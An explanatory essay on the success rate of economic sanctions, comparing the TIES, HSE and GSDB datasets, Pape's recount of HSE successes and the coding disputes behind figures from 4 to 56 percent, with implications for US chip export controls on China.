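# How often economic sanctions win policy concessions, and what the record implies for chip controls on China

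## What a sanction is and what counts as a concession

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that one or more governments place on a country to change what its government does. The government that threatens or imposes them is the sender, and the government whose policy it wants to change is the target. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), the paper behind the TIES dataset of 1,412 cases, lists tariffs, export controls, embargoes, import bans, travel bans, asset freezes, aid cuts and blockades. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier.

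Researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled a collection of 115 cases (the HSE dataset) and put the success rate at 34 percent. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the same cases and accepted 5 as successes, a little over 4 percent. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets change their policies in over half of cases when threats are counted along with imposed sanctions.

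Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some people expect these controls to bring Beijing to negotiate on AI. How likely that seems depends heavily on whether one assumes that sanctions win concessions 5 percent of the time or 50 percent, and published research can be cited for either figure. Much of the gap comes from which cases researchers include and which outcomes they count as concessions.

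### One episode from demand to outcome

In 2018 the United States and Turkey had a dispute over Andrew Brunson, an American pastor whom Turkey had held since late 2016 on espionage and terrorism-related charges. The US demand was his release. A demand is the policy change that a sender asks for in return for not imposing sanctions or for lifting them. On 25 July a court in Izmir refused to free him and moved him to house arrest, according to Middle East Eye's *Turkey and US lift sanctions as relations warm following Brunson's release*.

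Washington threatened to sanction Turkey if it did not let Brunson go. The threat stage is the period between a threat and any sanction taking effect. Many disputes end at this stage because the target gives way or the sender loses interest. In TIES, 567 of the 1,412 cases never went beyond a threat. Turkey kept Brunson in custody, and the Trump administration "made good on its threat" (Tol and Erdemir 2018, *US sanctions on Turkish ministers require recalibration*).

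An imposed sanction is a restriction that has taken effect. In this case it came on 1 August, when the US Treasury placed financial restrictions on Turkey's justice and interior ministers. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin restated the demand, saying the United States expected Turkey "to release him immediately" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US announces sanctions against Turkish cabinet ministers over Brunson arrest*). Ankara protested the same day and promised an equivalent response. A filing with the US securities regulator, reproduced by CapEdge, gives the dates of what followed. On 3 August President Erdoğan ordered a freeze on the assets of two US officials. On 10 August President Trump announced that he would double tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium. On 12 October a Turkish court sentenced Brunson to just over three years, reduced the sentence to time served and let him leave. The United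 States lifted its sanctions on the two ministers on 2 November, as the Associated Press (2018) reported, and Turkey lifted its own.

A concession is a change in the target's policy that meets all or part of the demand. The TIES coders call this acquiescence and grade it as partial or complete. They distinguish it from a negotiated settlement, in which both sides give something, from a stalemate, and from capitulation by the sender. TIES stops at 2005, so it does not include the Brunson case, which coders could have classified differently. Turkey freed Brunson, but only ten weeks after Washington had asked for his immediate release, and after convicting him in a prosecution that Mnuchin had called unacceptable. One coder might enter complete acquiescence and another partial.

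It is harder to tell whether the sanctions caused the release. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that the Turkish currency had already fallen considerably before August, amid worries about the rule of law, corporate debt and a stronger dollar. Some of the financial distress that may have influenced the Turkish government therefore began before the sanctions on the two ministers.

Pape credits sanctions with success only if an episode passes three tests:

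- the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded
- the threat or the sanction came before the target changed its behaviour
- no other explanation for the change is more credible.

He excludes trivial gestures under the first test. In 1956, for example, Britain and France wanted international control of the Suez Canal and its tolls, but President Nasser of Egypt offered only to let foreign ships use their own pilots, under the final authority of an Egyptian pilot. Brunson's release passes the first two tests fairly easily, but whether it passes the third is debatable. Other researchers rely more on what governments announce. The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB), which has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, bases its outcomes on public documents and official statements by the sender. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution with statements that end sanctions after many years,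 because the sender's objectives may have changed.

### Four uses of economic pressure

An export ban can serve several purposes, and Pape classifies economic pressure by purpose. He reserves the term "economic sanctions" for pressure that lowers the target's overall economic welfare to coerce its government into changing its political behaviour. The pressure may work directly, when the government decides the issue is not worth the economic harm, or indirectly, when the population forces the government to concede or overthrows it. A US threat to punish China economically over human rights is a sanction under this definition.

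Pape calls a threat of economic punishment over copyright infringement a trade war rather than a sanction, because the sender wants better commercial terms. In a trade war, the target chooses whichever course will leave it richer, whereas the target of a sanction already knows that conceding would leave it richer and has to decide whether its political aim is worth the economic loss.

Economic warfare seeks to weaken a rival's whole economy to reduce its military power. Nigeria's blockade of Biafra, the region that tried to secede in 1967, made it harder for Biafra to import weapons or pay for them, and could do so without any Biafran concession. A strategic embargo is a narrower version, in which the sender withholds specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in the rival's military capability. The standard example is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and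 its allies coordinated their limits on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Pape does not count strategic embargoes as sanctions because they are not conditional on anything the target does and so, in his view, do not coerce.

One measure can serve two of these purposes. The Allies blockaded Germany in the First World War both to reduce its military strength and to make its population press for surrender. Pape counts the blockade as successful economic warfare because it contributed to Germany's defeat, but as a failed sanction because the German government held out until its military position was hopeless.

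David Baldwin, whose book *Economic Statecraft* (1985) shaped the field, wanted a much wider definition. He would include trade disputes, economic warfare, shows of resolve to third countries and efforts to rally support at home, and he argued that imposing costs on a target for non-compliance is already a partial success. His definition takes in goals that senders often have. Pape replies that the causes of success probably differ from one goal to another, and that a definition that rules out failure cannot be tested. The second objection is decisive for measuring a success rate, because by Baldwin's standard every sanction that imposes costs on the target is at least a partial success.

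The datasets do not follow Pape's boundaries closely. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott include impairing an enemy's military potential among the goals of sanctions. Trade disputes make up 672 of the 1,412 TIES cases, and Morgan and colleagues leave it to users to remove them. The chip controls are also a borderline case. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, writes that there is little expectation that Washington will lift them in the foreseeable future, whatever policy China adopts.

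### Economic damage and policy change

"Effective" has two meanings in this literature. Economists usually study what sanctions do to the target's trade, growth or banks, and often call a sanction effective when the damage is large. Political scientists ask whether the target did what the sender wanted. Felbermayr and colleagues illustrate the difference with Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Economists tended to argue that sanctions would cost Iraq so much that Saddam Hussein would withdraw within a year. Many political scientists doubted it, because they thought a leader who values something enough to fight for it will accept heavy economic losses to keep it. The United States and its allies went to war to restore Kuwait before a year had passed, so neither prediction was fully tested. By 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, almost all scholars in both fields agreed that sanctions would do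 serious economic harm but would not make Russia leave.

Sanctions often do damage without changing policy. Tufts University's summary of a study of the sanctions on Iraq and Iran describes crippling costs and no observable concessions in either case. Sanctions can also succeed without doing damage. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott count US and Canadian pressure on South Korea in 1975 as a success, though they put the economic loss at nil. This can happen because a target that gives in when sanctions are only threatened avoids the damage. The target weighs the loss it expects against the value it places on the issue, so a loss large enough to settle a dispute over a prisoner may be far too small to settle one over territory.

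Evidence that Chinese firms pay more for computing power, or cannot buy the best chips, would therefore show that the controls cause economic harm. Whether that harm would lead Beijing to negotiate also depends on what Washington asks of it and would give up in return.

### Base rates, reference classes and unfinished cases

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases, and forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. They call this class the reference class, and they choose it because they judge its members similar enough to the new case. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose a forecaster has 20 past cases of sanctions, some of which are still in force. In 12 cases the sender wanted something small, such as the release of a prisoner, and in 8 it wanted a rival to abandon a weapons programme.

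| Reference class | Conceded | Failed | Unfinished | Success rate, unfinished counted as failures | Success rate, unfinished dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small demands | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Weapons programmes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| All cases | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

A forecaster assessing a new dispute over weapons could correctly calculate a concession rate of 13, 25, 30 or 43 percent from this one set of cases. The narrow class is more like the new dispute, but it is so small that one more concession would raise its rate from 13 to 25 percent. The broad class gives a steadier rate, but it includes many disputes over prisoners.

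A reference class can also mislead because of how its cases came to researchers' attention. Early sanctions researchers mostly studied single famous cases, such as the US embargo on Cuba, and concluded that sanctions do not work. Morgan and colleagues point out that these cases were famous because they had dragged on without success. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases researchers observe differ systematically from the ones they do not.

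Unfinished cases are difficult to count. Treating them as failures assumes that none will ever succeed. Dropping them assumes that they will eventually succeed as often as the finished ones did, which is doubtful because targets that give way quickly also end their cases quickly, leaving the stubborn targets among the unfinished cases. The problem is worst for recent sanctions. In the GSDB, 95 percent of the sanctions that began in the 2020s are still in place, compared with 5.4 percent of those from the 1950s. Morgan and colleagues had planned to extend TIES to 2010 but stopped at 2005, partly because so many of the later cases were unresolved.

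They publish success rates both for all cases and for those with a known outcome. They know the final outcome of 1,024 cases; the other 388 were either still running or had ended with a result the coders could not establish. Targets acquiesced, fully or in part, in 384 cases, which is 27.2 percent of all cases and 37.5 percent of those with a known outcome. Adding the 192 negotiated settlements raises the two figures to 40.8 and 56.3 percent. The highest rate is about twice the lowest, though all four come from the same dataset and coding. Only the highest is above half, and it depends on two generous choices, counting settlements as successes and excluding cases without a known outcome.

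The success rate of sanctions in defence of human rights, the most common objective in the GSDB, depends heavily on whether unfinished cases are counted. Senders cited this objective in 455 cases. Felbermayr and colleagues find that about 40 percent of these are still in place, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. The success rate is therefore about 40 percent if unfinished cases are included and about 67 percent if they are excluded. The final rate could range from 40 percent, if all the sanctions still in force fail, to 80 percent, if they all succeed.

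## How the first large dataset arrived at a 34 percent success rate

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott started work on the HSE dataset in 1982, a few years after both had helped design sanctions at the US Treasury. Their first study, published in 1983 with help from Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that sanctions had achieved their objectives in about a third of cases, and the figure has hardly moved since. Malcolm Baldrige, Ronald Reagan's commerce secretary, reportedly kept the study's advice on an index card for cabinet debates. Pape notes that in December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait, though it might take one to two years.

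### Which cases are in the collection

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) defines a sanction as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations. Customary relations are those that would probably have continued otherwise, so stopping aid can count as a sanction even if no contract required the aid. The government must also want to change the target's political behaviour. Officials are often vague about their aims, so the book supplements their public statements with the assessments of journalists and historians.

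They leave out several kinds of economic pressure:

- ordinary bargaining over trade, tax and other commercial matters, although they keep disputes over expropriated property because these often had a political side during the Cold War
- sanctions over labour rights or the environment
- offers of new aid or credit, unless the sender pairs them closely with sanctions
- export controls meant only to keep weapons and military supplies from a country
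- measures taken by state or local governments, such as the pressure from New York and California on Swiss banks in the 1990s.

The collection includes CoCom's strategic embargo and its Chinese counterpart, ChinCom, despite the rule on export controls, because the United States and some of its allies also wanted to weaken the Soviet and Chinese economies. Neither case counts as a success.

An episode begins with the first recorded official threat or sanction, whether or not anyone announced it at the time. It ends when the sender or the target changes policy significantly, or when the campaign fades out.

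The 1985 edition covered 103 cases and the 1990 edition 116. Barbara Oegg joined the team for the 2007 edition, which has 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Of these, 127 began by the end of 1990, eleven more than the 1990 edition covered, so the team must have added or split some cases from the earlier years. They describe another 13 cases from after 2000 but exclude them from the statistics.

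The success rate is a share of the 204 observations drawn from the 174 cases. Hufbauer and colleagues divide a case when it has more than one target, when the sender's aims changed over time, or when the sender pursued two ambitious goals at once, so a few large disputes count several times. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 counts as two successes, one against the United States and one against the Netherlands. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 counts as three failures, against the United States, Britain and France.

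### How the scoring works

Each observation receives two scores from 1 to 4.

| Score | How far the sender achieved its aim | How much sanctions contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed outcome | Negative contribution |
| 2 | Unclear but possibly positive outcome | Little or no contribution |
| 3 | Positive outcome, with goals partly realised | Substantial contribution |
| 4 | Successful outcome, with goals largely or entirely realised | Decisive contribution |

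Hufbauer and colleagues multiply the two scores and call any product of 9 or more a success. Since 2 times 4 is only 8, an episode must score at least 3 on both scales. This means the sender got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions made a substantial contribution. How large that contribution must be is less clear, because Hufbauer and colleagues call a 3 "substantial" in the scoring guide and "modest" in a later chapter.

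Greece's sanctions against Albania in 1994 and 1995 are a clear success. Albania had jailed leaders of its ethnic Greek community as Greek spies, and Greece blocked European Union aid to Albania to get their prison terms shortened. Albania's economy was in trouble, which gave Greece considerable leverage. The case scores 4 for the outcome and 4 for the contribution of sanctions, which multiply to 16. If either score were one point lower, the product would be 12, which still counts as a success.

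India's sanctions on Nepal in 1989 and 1990 are a borderline case. India wanted Nepal to reduce its ties with China, and the sanctions cost Nepal an estimated 4.6 percent of its national product. Hufbauer and colleagues score the case 3 on each scale and multiply the two scores to get 9, which counts as a success. If they had judged Nepal's response unclear, or thought sanctions did little to bring it about, the result would have been 6, a failure. An extra point on either scale would have raised it to 12, still a success.

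Two entries for South Africa also differ by only one point, in their contribution scores. The United Nations kept sanctions on the country from 1962 to 1994, and the United States and the Commonwealth imposed their own from 1985 to 1991. Both entries score 4 for the outcome because apartheid ended. The UN campaign gets 2 for its contribution, so its overall score is 8 and it counts as a failure. The US and Commonwealth campaign gets 3, which brings its overall score to 12 and makes it a success. Counting cases without looking at the scores would show only one failure and one success against apartheid.

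Hufbauer and colleagues divide the Second World War in the same way. They count the Allied sanctions on Germany and Japan once for the goal of weakening each country's armed forces and once for the goal of changing its regime. They give all four outcomes a 4, but score the sanctions' contribution as 3 for the military goal and 2 for regime change, so the war adds two successes and two failures to the total.

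The table tallies the scores printed for all 204 observations and shows how many are close to the cutoff for success. The four cells at the lower right are the successes.

| Outcome score | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 22 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 29 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 70 successes have the top score on both scales. Each of the other 58 has at least one 3 and would count as a failure if the scorer had given a 2 instead. Another 56 cases are failures by a single point. If a stricter scorer took a point from each of those 58 successes, the rate would fall to 6 percent, and if a more lenient one added a point to each of those 56 failures, it would rise to 62 percent. These are outer limits, because no real scorer would err in the same direction every time.

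Hufbauer says in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that he and his colleagues "apply tolerant standards". He describes outcomes as a continuum from dismal failure to total victory, and they count outcomes past a chosen point as successes. He thinks total victory is rare in diplomacy and that sanctions can succeed while delivering only part of what the sender wanted. That is a reasonable standard for judging a policy, but a forecaster who uses the 34 percent as a base rate is estimating the chance of at least a partial concession, and should expect full compliance less often.

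### Why some authors cite a third and others a quarter

Pape reports 40 successes in 115 cases for the 1990 edition, or 34.8 percent, which is the usual source of the 34 percent figure. The compilers counted 41 successes because they treated US pressure on Egypt in 1963 as two successes but entered it only once in the database. The 2007 edition has 70 successes in 204 observations, or 34.3 percent. Hufbauer later extended the collection to 224 episodes, and his table adds up to 76 successes, or 33.9 percent.

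Each edition contains most of the cases in the one before, which helps keep the rate steady. But the newer cases have a similar success rate, at 36 percent for observations that began between 1990 and 2000.

The American record changed much more than the overall rate. The following figures come from the 2007 edition. "United States alone" means that the United States was the only sender and international cooperation was minor or absent.

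| Period in which sanctions began | All senders | United States, alone or with others | United States alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–44 | 7 of 16 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 1945–69 | 16 of 47 (34%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| 1970–89 | 23 of 75 (31%) | 13 of 54 (24%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| 1990–2000 | 24 of 66 (36%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Whole period | 70 of 204 (34%) | 47 of 140 (34%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

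The success rate is about a third across the whole dataset and about a quarter for US sanctions in the 1970s and 1980s. Authors who quote either figure do not always say which country imposed the sanctions or what period the figure covers.

In the 2007 scores, 21 of the 70 observations that began between 1973 and 1989 are successes, or 30 percent, and extending the period to 2000 gives 33 percent. These scores don't support the 24 percent rate that readers may see for all sanctions begun after 1973, and the sharp fall in success is in the US record.

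Hufbauer and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to the shrinking role of the United States in the world economy. After the Second World War, the country was the main supplier of many critical goods and, well into the 1960s, the main source of aid to developing countries. Later targets could more easily find another supplier or lender. The last column is a closer comparison for a measure that Washington takes without its allies than the overall 34 percent success rate, although the figure for the 1990s is based on only 11 observations.

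### What the rate leaves out

Sanctions were threatened but never imposed in 11 of the 204 HSE observations, about 5 percent, compared with 40 percent of the cases in TIES. The HSE success rate is therefore close to a rate for imposed sanctions, and the effect of the missing threats must be assessed separately.

The dataset also overrepresents famous disputes and large powers. The United States is a sender in 109 of the 174 cases. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers, because English-language sources often cover such sanctions poorly and the team could not afford research in other languages. They may also have missed sanctions that major powers imposed quietly for modest aims, and private threats that were never carried out.

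These omissions probably make the success rate too low. About half of the modest demands in the collection succeed, and a private threat that works leaves little record. But a private threat that the target ignores and the sender forgets can leave just as little, so the size of the error is unknown.

Unfinished cases also lower the rate. Hufbauer and colleagues mark 17 observations as still in force when the book went to press, among them US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and North Korea. All 17 score below 9, so they count as failures in the 34 percent figure. Dropping them would raise the rate to 37 percent. Some of these verdicts are bound to be provisional. In 2014 Hufbauer graded the sanctions on Iran a marginal failure, because they had brought Tehran to negotiate without ending its nuclear ambitions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme the following year.

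Even the outcome score, which seems the more factual of the two, takes some judgement. US sanctions on Libya were meant to end its support for terrorism, stop its weapons programmes and destabilise Muammar Gadhafi's government. By 2003 Gadhafi had given way on terrorism and weapons, but he was still in power when the 2007 edition appeared. The case still has an outcome score of 4, and counts as a success, in both the list of regime change cases and the list of cases about military potential.

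The contribution score is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the target would have done without sanctions, which nobody can observe. Hufbauer and colleagues rely heavily on earlier studies of each episode. They acknowledge "a good deal of subjective evaluation" and say the method works better when at least two scholars have examined a case. Scores for obscure cases are therefore likely to be less reliable than scores for major ones, which several scholars have studied.

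This second score lowers the HSE success rate from 54 to 34 percent. Senders achieved at least part of their aim in 111 of the 204 observations, but in 41 of those Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had contributed little or nothing, or had done harm, and so they recorded a failure. If they had been more sceptical about the remaining 70, the rate would be below a third.

Cases that ended in fighting are the hardest to judge, and Pape disputes many of them. Britain froze Argentine assets in 1982 while its forces retook the Falkland Islands. The freeze made it harder for Argentina to buy weapons, and Hufbauer and colleagues give the sanctions a 3 for their contribution, which makes the case a success. US sanctions on Panama from 1987 failed to dislodge Manuel Noriega, and American troops removed him. Hufbauer and colleagues give those sanctions a 2, which makes the case a failure.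 Both senders got what they wanted by military force, and the verdicts differ because of one point in the score for the sanctions' contribution.

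## The dispute over how successes were coded

Pape reviewed each of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition of the HSE dataset and accepted 5. He attributed 18 to force, found no meaningful concession in 8, classed 6 as something other than economic sanctions, and left 3 undecided. The debate that followed, much of it in the journal *International Security*, concerned both his judgments of individual cases and how to define success.

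### The rules for separating sanctions from force

Most of Pape's rejections turn on the last of his three tests, that no other explanation for the target's change is more credible. He has specific rules for disputes in which somebody also used or threatened force:

- If an army defeated the target, sanctions get no credit, because a target that held out until its defeat had not given way to economic pressure.
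- If a coup or assassination removed the government, sanctions get credit only if the sender did not also give the plotters direct assurances or the means to succeed.
- If the target faced both economic and military pressure, timing decides. When a concession came long after the sanctions but soon after a military threat, he credits the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time.
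- If the two kinds of pressure began within days of each other, only such statements can separate them. Without any, the case is indeterminate.

The table sorts the 40 cases by the sender's goal, as the HSE team classified it, and by Pape's verdict.

| Goal | Settled by force | No real concession | Not a sanction | Indeterminate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change (17 cases) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
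| Destabilising a government (11) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disrupting a military adventure (5) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impairing military potential (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other major change (5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All (40) | 18 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The 18 cases settled by force consist of 6 military victories, 7 retreats under military threat and 5 coups with foreign backing. India's pressure on Hyderabad in 1948 ended when Indian troops invaded and the state's forces surrendered within days. In South Vietnam in 1963, the United States delayed a decision on $18.5 million of new aid but did not cut any existing aid. American officials also told the generals plotting against President Diem that Washington would not oppose a coup. The entry for the League of Nations and Greece in 1925 seems to be a plain mistake, because the League discussed sanctions but decided against them and chose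 a naval demonstration instead.

Some advocates argue that sanctions need more time than governments allow. Pape tested this claim in his recount. The cases he accepted as successes or left undecided took an average of 14 months from sanctions to success, while the 18 settled by force lasted 30 months. Most governments imposing sanctions had apparently given them a fair trial before force settled the dispute.

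Most of the five accepted cases are small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv, El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in prison, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after buying Chinese anti-aircraft guns. Pape has doubts even about these. He found no evidence that the Soviet or Salvadoran government had wanted to act differently, and he credits sanctions with the South Korean decision only because he lacked firm documentation of other explanations.

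However, his review was biased because it could only lower the number of successes. He re-examined each of the 40 successes but reported no similar search for missed successes among the 75 failures.

### Cases that support two readings

The Suez crisis of 1956 has two entries in the dataset, one for Western pressure on Egypt and one for American pressure on Britain and France. British and French troops invaded Egypt on 5 November. The next day the United States refused Britain dollar credits to pay for oil, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire. In early December they agreed to withdraw all their forces.

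People who credit economic pressure for the ceasefire rely on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister. Macmillan claimed that Washington was selling pounds to threaten the British economy, and that he had told the cabinet on 6 November that reserves had fallen by $280 million in a week. Pape found that the loss recorded by the Treasury was $85 million, and that American holdings of sterling fell by only $11 million between the end of September and the end of the year. Pape attributes the ceasefire to a Soviet letter that hinted at a rocket attack on Britain. In a telegram to President Eisenhower on 7 November, Prime Minister Anthony Eden gave the danger of a major war as the reason for his decision and did not mention economic pressure.

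The evidence against Macmillan's figures is good, but the case for the Soviet threat is weaker. Eden also told the French prime minister that Eisenhower had phoned him and that he could not go on without the United States, which suggests that American displeasure mattered at least as much as the Soviet threat. The full withdrawal needs a separate explanation. Later in November, Washington blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund money to speed the withdrawal, and Britain agreed to leave a month after the Soviet letter. By Pape's own rule on timing, the economic measure better explains that concession. He discounts it because the main crisis was over by then, so his verdict depends on treating the ceasefire as the outcome that mattered.

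In Taiwan's case, the dispute is over whether the target conceded at all. In August 1976 the United States held up a shipment of nuclear fuel and the licences for two reactors, and demanded that Taiwan stop reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield material for bombs. Taiwan dismantled one acknowledged facility in early 1977. According to Pape, it went on reprocessing at a larger secret plant until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. Hufbauer still wrote in 2014 that the mere threat of sanctions had dissuaded Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Losing the acknowledged facility may have slowed the programme, which would support Hufbauer's reading, but if Pape's account is correct, Taiwan did not meet the American demand to stop reprocessing.

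Pape's standard looks too strict for Poland, another case in which he found only trivial concessions. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions to make it lift martial law, free political prisoners and move towards democracy. Between 1983 and 1986 Poland lifted martial law and gradually released all its political prisoners. Pape objects that the government replaced some of the martial laws with harsher ones, kept banning anticommunist activity and became democratic only after Moscow loosened its control. These are good reasons to deny that the sanctions won democracy, but weaker reasons to call the release of every political prisoner trivial. A coder who accepts partial success could reasonably count the release as one.

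After Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies in 1938, the companies boycotted Mexican oil, the United States delayed loans, and Britain broke off diplomatic relations. Mexico eventually compensated the companies, with about $42 million for the American ones in 1942 and $130 million for the British ones in 1947. The HSE team counts the case as a success, but Pape thinks the senders wanted only compensation and treats it as a trade dispute. He adds that if the issue was Mexico's right to expropriate, the sanctions failed, because Mexico kept that right. The case can therefore be coded as a success, a failure or not a sanctions case at all, and new documents would not settle which coding is right.

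Soviet pressure on Finland in 1958 is harder to dismiss as a commercial dispute. The Finnish government fell, and Moscow had demanded that communists join the next one. Pape classes the dispute as commercial because Moscow dropped that demand once the new prime minister promised to redirect trade towards the east.

The Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia is one of the indeterminate cases. In December 1948 the United States suspended Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands East Indies, though only $14 million remained to withhold. In March 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned that domestic pressure might force a cut in aid to the Netherlands itself. On 7 May the Dutch agreed to a timetable for independence. By then about 120,000 Dutch troops faced 350,000 guerrillas and were retreating in several places.

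The Netherlands' dependence on American money is a reason to credit sanctions. Pape replies that the military position alone would have forced the Dutch to leave, and that it is unclear whether they took the threat to their aid seriously. Better evidence from the Dutch cabinet could show what ministers feared most, but not with certainty what they would have done under military or economic pressure alone.

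### Measuring the gap between 40 and 5

As shares of the same 115 cases, the two counts are 34.8 percent and 4.3 percent. One way to judge the size of this gap is to compare it with the uncertainty that comes from having only 115 cases. The Wilson method calculates a 95 percent interval from the observed rate p, the number of cases n, and z, which is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

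Statisticians often prefer this method for low rates because the simpler plus-or-minus method can produce a lower limit below zero. The interval runs from 27 to 44 percent for 40 successes in 115 cases, and from 2 to 10 percent for 5 successes. The gap between the two intervals is about 17 percentage points.

The intervals are only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that cases are independent draws from a stable process, and sanctions episodes are not. The intervals also understate the importance of coding here, because both counts use the same 115 disputes, so random variation in which disputes occurred cannot explain any of the difference between them.

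The next table removes Pape's rejected cases one group at a time. All 115 cases stay in the denominator throughout.

| Cases counted as successes | Number | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HSE successes | 40 | 35% | 27 to 44% |
| Without the 8 that lack a real concession | 32 | 28% | 20 to 37% |
| Also without the 6 that are not sanctions | 26 | 23% | 16 to 31% |
| Also without the 3 indeterminate cases | 23 | 20% | 14 to 28% |
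| Also without the 18 settled by force | 5 | 4% | 2 to 10% |

About half of the gap comes from the 18 cases settled by force. Counting those cases as successes for sanctions, while accepting all of Pape's other objections, would give a success rate of 20 percent.

The choice of denominator matters much less. Pape also calculates a rate on 85 cases, after removing 10 cases of wartime disruption, 15 trade disputes or strategic embargoes, and 5 cases that the HSE team counted twice. The rate is 6 percent, or 9 percent if the indeterminate cases count as successes. He seems to have subtracted the double counts from a total that already excluded them, but correcting this would only change the rate from 5 of 85 to 5 of 90, still about 6 percent.

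### Contribution and cause

Elliott (1998), in *The Sanctions Glass*, replied that Pape had misread the study's purpose. She and her co-authors had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, but he had treated their work as a claim that sanctions caused them. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, defended his original findings.

Elliott's description fits the HSE scoring, which requires sanctions to have contributed to the outcome, but not to have been enough alone. Pape accepts, for example, that bans on arms sales may have helped Britain slightly in the Falklands war, because Argentina could not buy more Exocet missiles, its most effective weapon. A government planning a war would value that help, but it does not show that economic pressure would have made Argentina give up the islands, which is what someone using the success rate to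 forecast a concession would want to know.

Her reply also applies to only some of the cases Pape rejected. Sanctions cannot have contributed to a concession that the target never made, so her argument does not help with the 8 cases in which he found no concession. It also does not settle whether the 6 commercial disputes belong in the count. If her argument held for every case settled by force and every indeterminate case, there would be 26 successes, or 23 percent. Even that is too high, since the League's rejected sanctions could not have contributed much to Greece's withdrawal.

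However, attributing each concession to its single most credible explanation can hide cases where sanctions worked together with other causes. A fair test looks for ways sanctions might have helped, as Pape did for Rhodesia. Some scholars argue that the sanctions imposed after 1965 weakened the economy and created unemployment, which drove black Rhodesians to join the guerrillas who eventually forced the white government to give up power. Pape found that black employment grew by 44.1 percent between 1965 and 1975, slightly faster than the black population, and that the economy grew by almost 8 percent a year from 1967 to 1974. The guerrilla forces expanded later, after they received more Soviet and Chinese aid and new bases in Mozambique. This is good evidence against the recruitment argument, but it does not rule out that sanctions weakened the government in other ways.

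Hufbauer later wrote that sanctions seldom achieve major objectives without the use or threat of force. He also says that when sender and target were already adversaries, most of the partly successful cases involved force or the threat of it. On major demands, then, the two sides disagree more about whether sanctions that accompany force should count as successes than about what happened.

### Comparing sanctions with the alternatives

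Baldwin raises a different objection in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*. He argues that whether a government should use sanctions is a separate question from whether they achieve their aims. A government has to choose between sanctions, force, diplomacy and propaganda, so it needs to compare their costs and likely results. He notes that estimates of the success rate for starting a war range from 40 to 72 percent, but he distrusts them because studies of war often define victory loosely and ignore its cost.

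Sanctions can be a better choice than war even when they will probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning a dispute is worth 100 to the sender. War has a 60 percent chance of success and costs 50, so its expected net value is 10. Sanctions have only a 20 percent chance of success but cost 5, so their expected net value is higher, at 15.

This is a sound objection to one step in Pape's argument. Pape says he will not address whether sanctions are an effective substitute for war, since that would require comparing the two, but he later concludes from the low success rate that they are far from a reliable alternative to force. As Baldwin points out, the rate alone cannot support that conclusion. His point may also help explain why, according to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), scholars on both sides cite the HSE study, since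 a 34 percent success rate can look good or bad depending on the alternative. The objection does not change how often targets concede, and someone estimating the chance of a concession still needs that frequency, whatever a war would have achieved.

Baldwin argues that imposing costs on a target is itself a partial success. He borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a man buys a bullet and his opponent buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet was a good investment even though it hit nobody. Pape had already answered this view in 1998, arguing that a target's losses do not turn a failure into a success.

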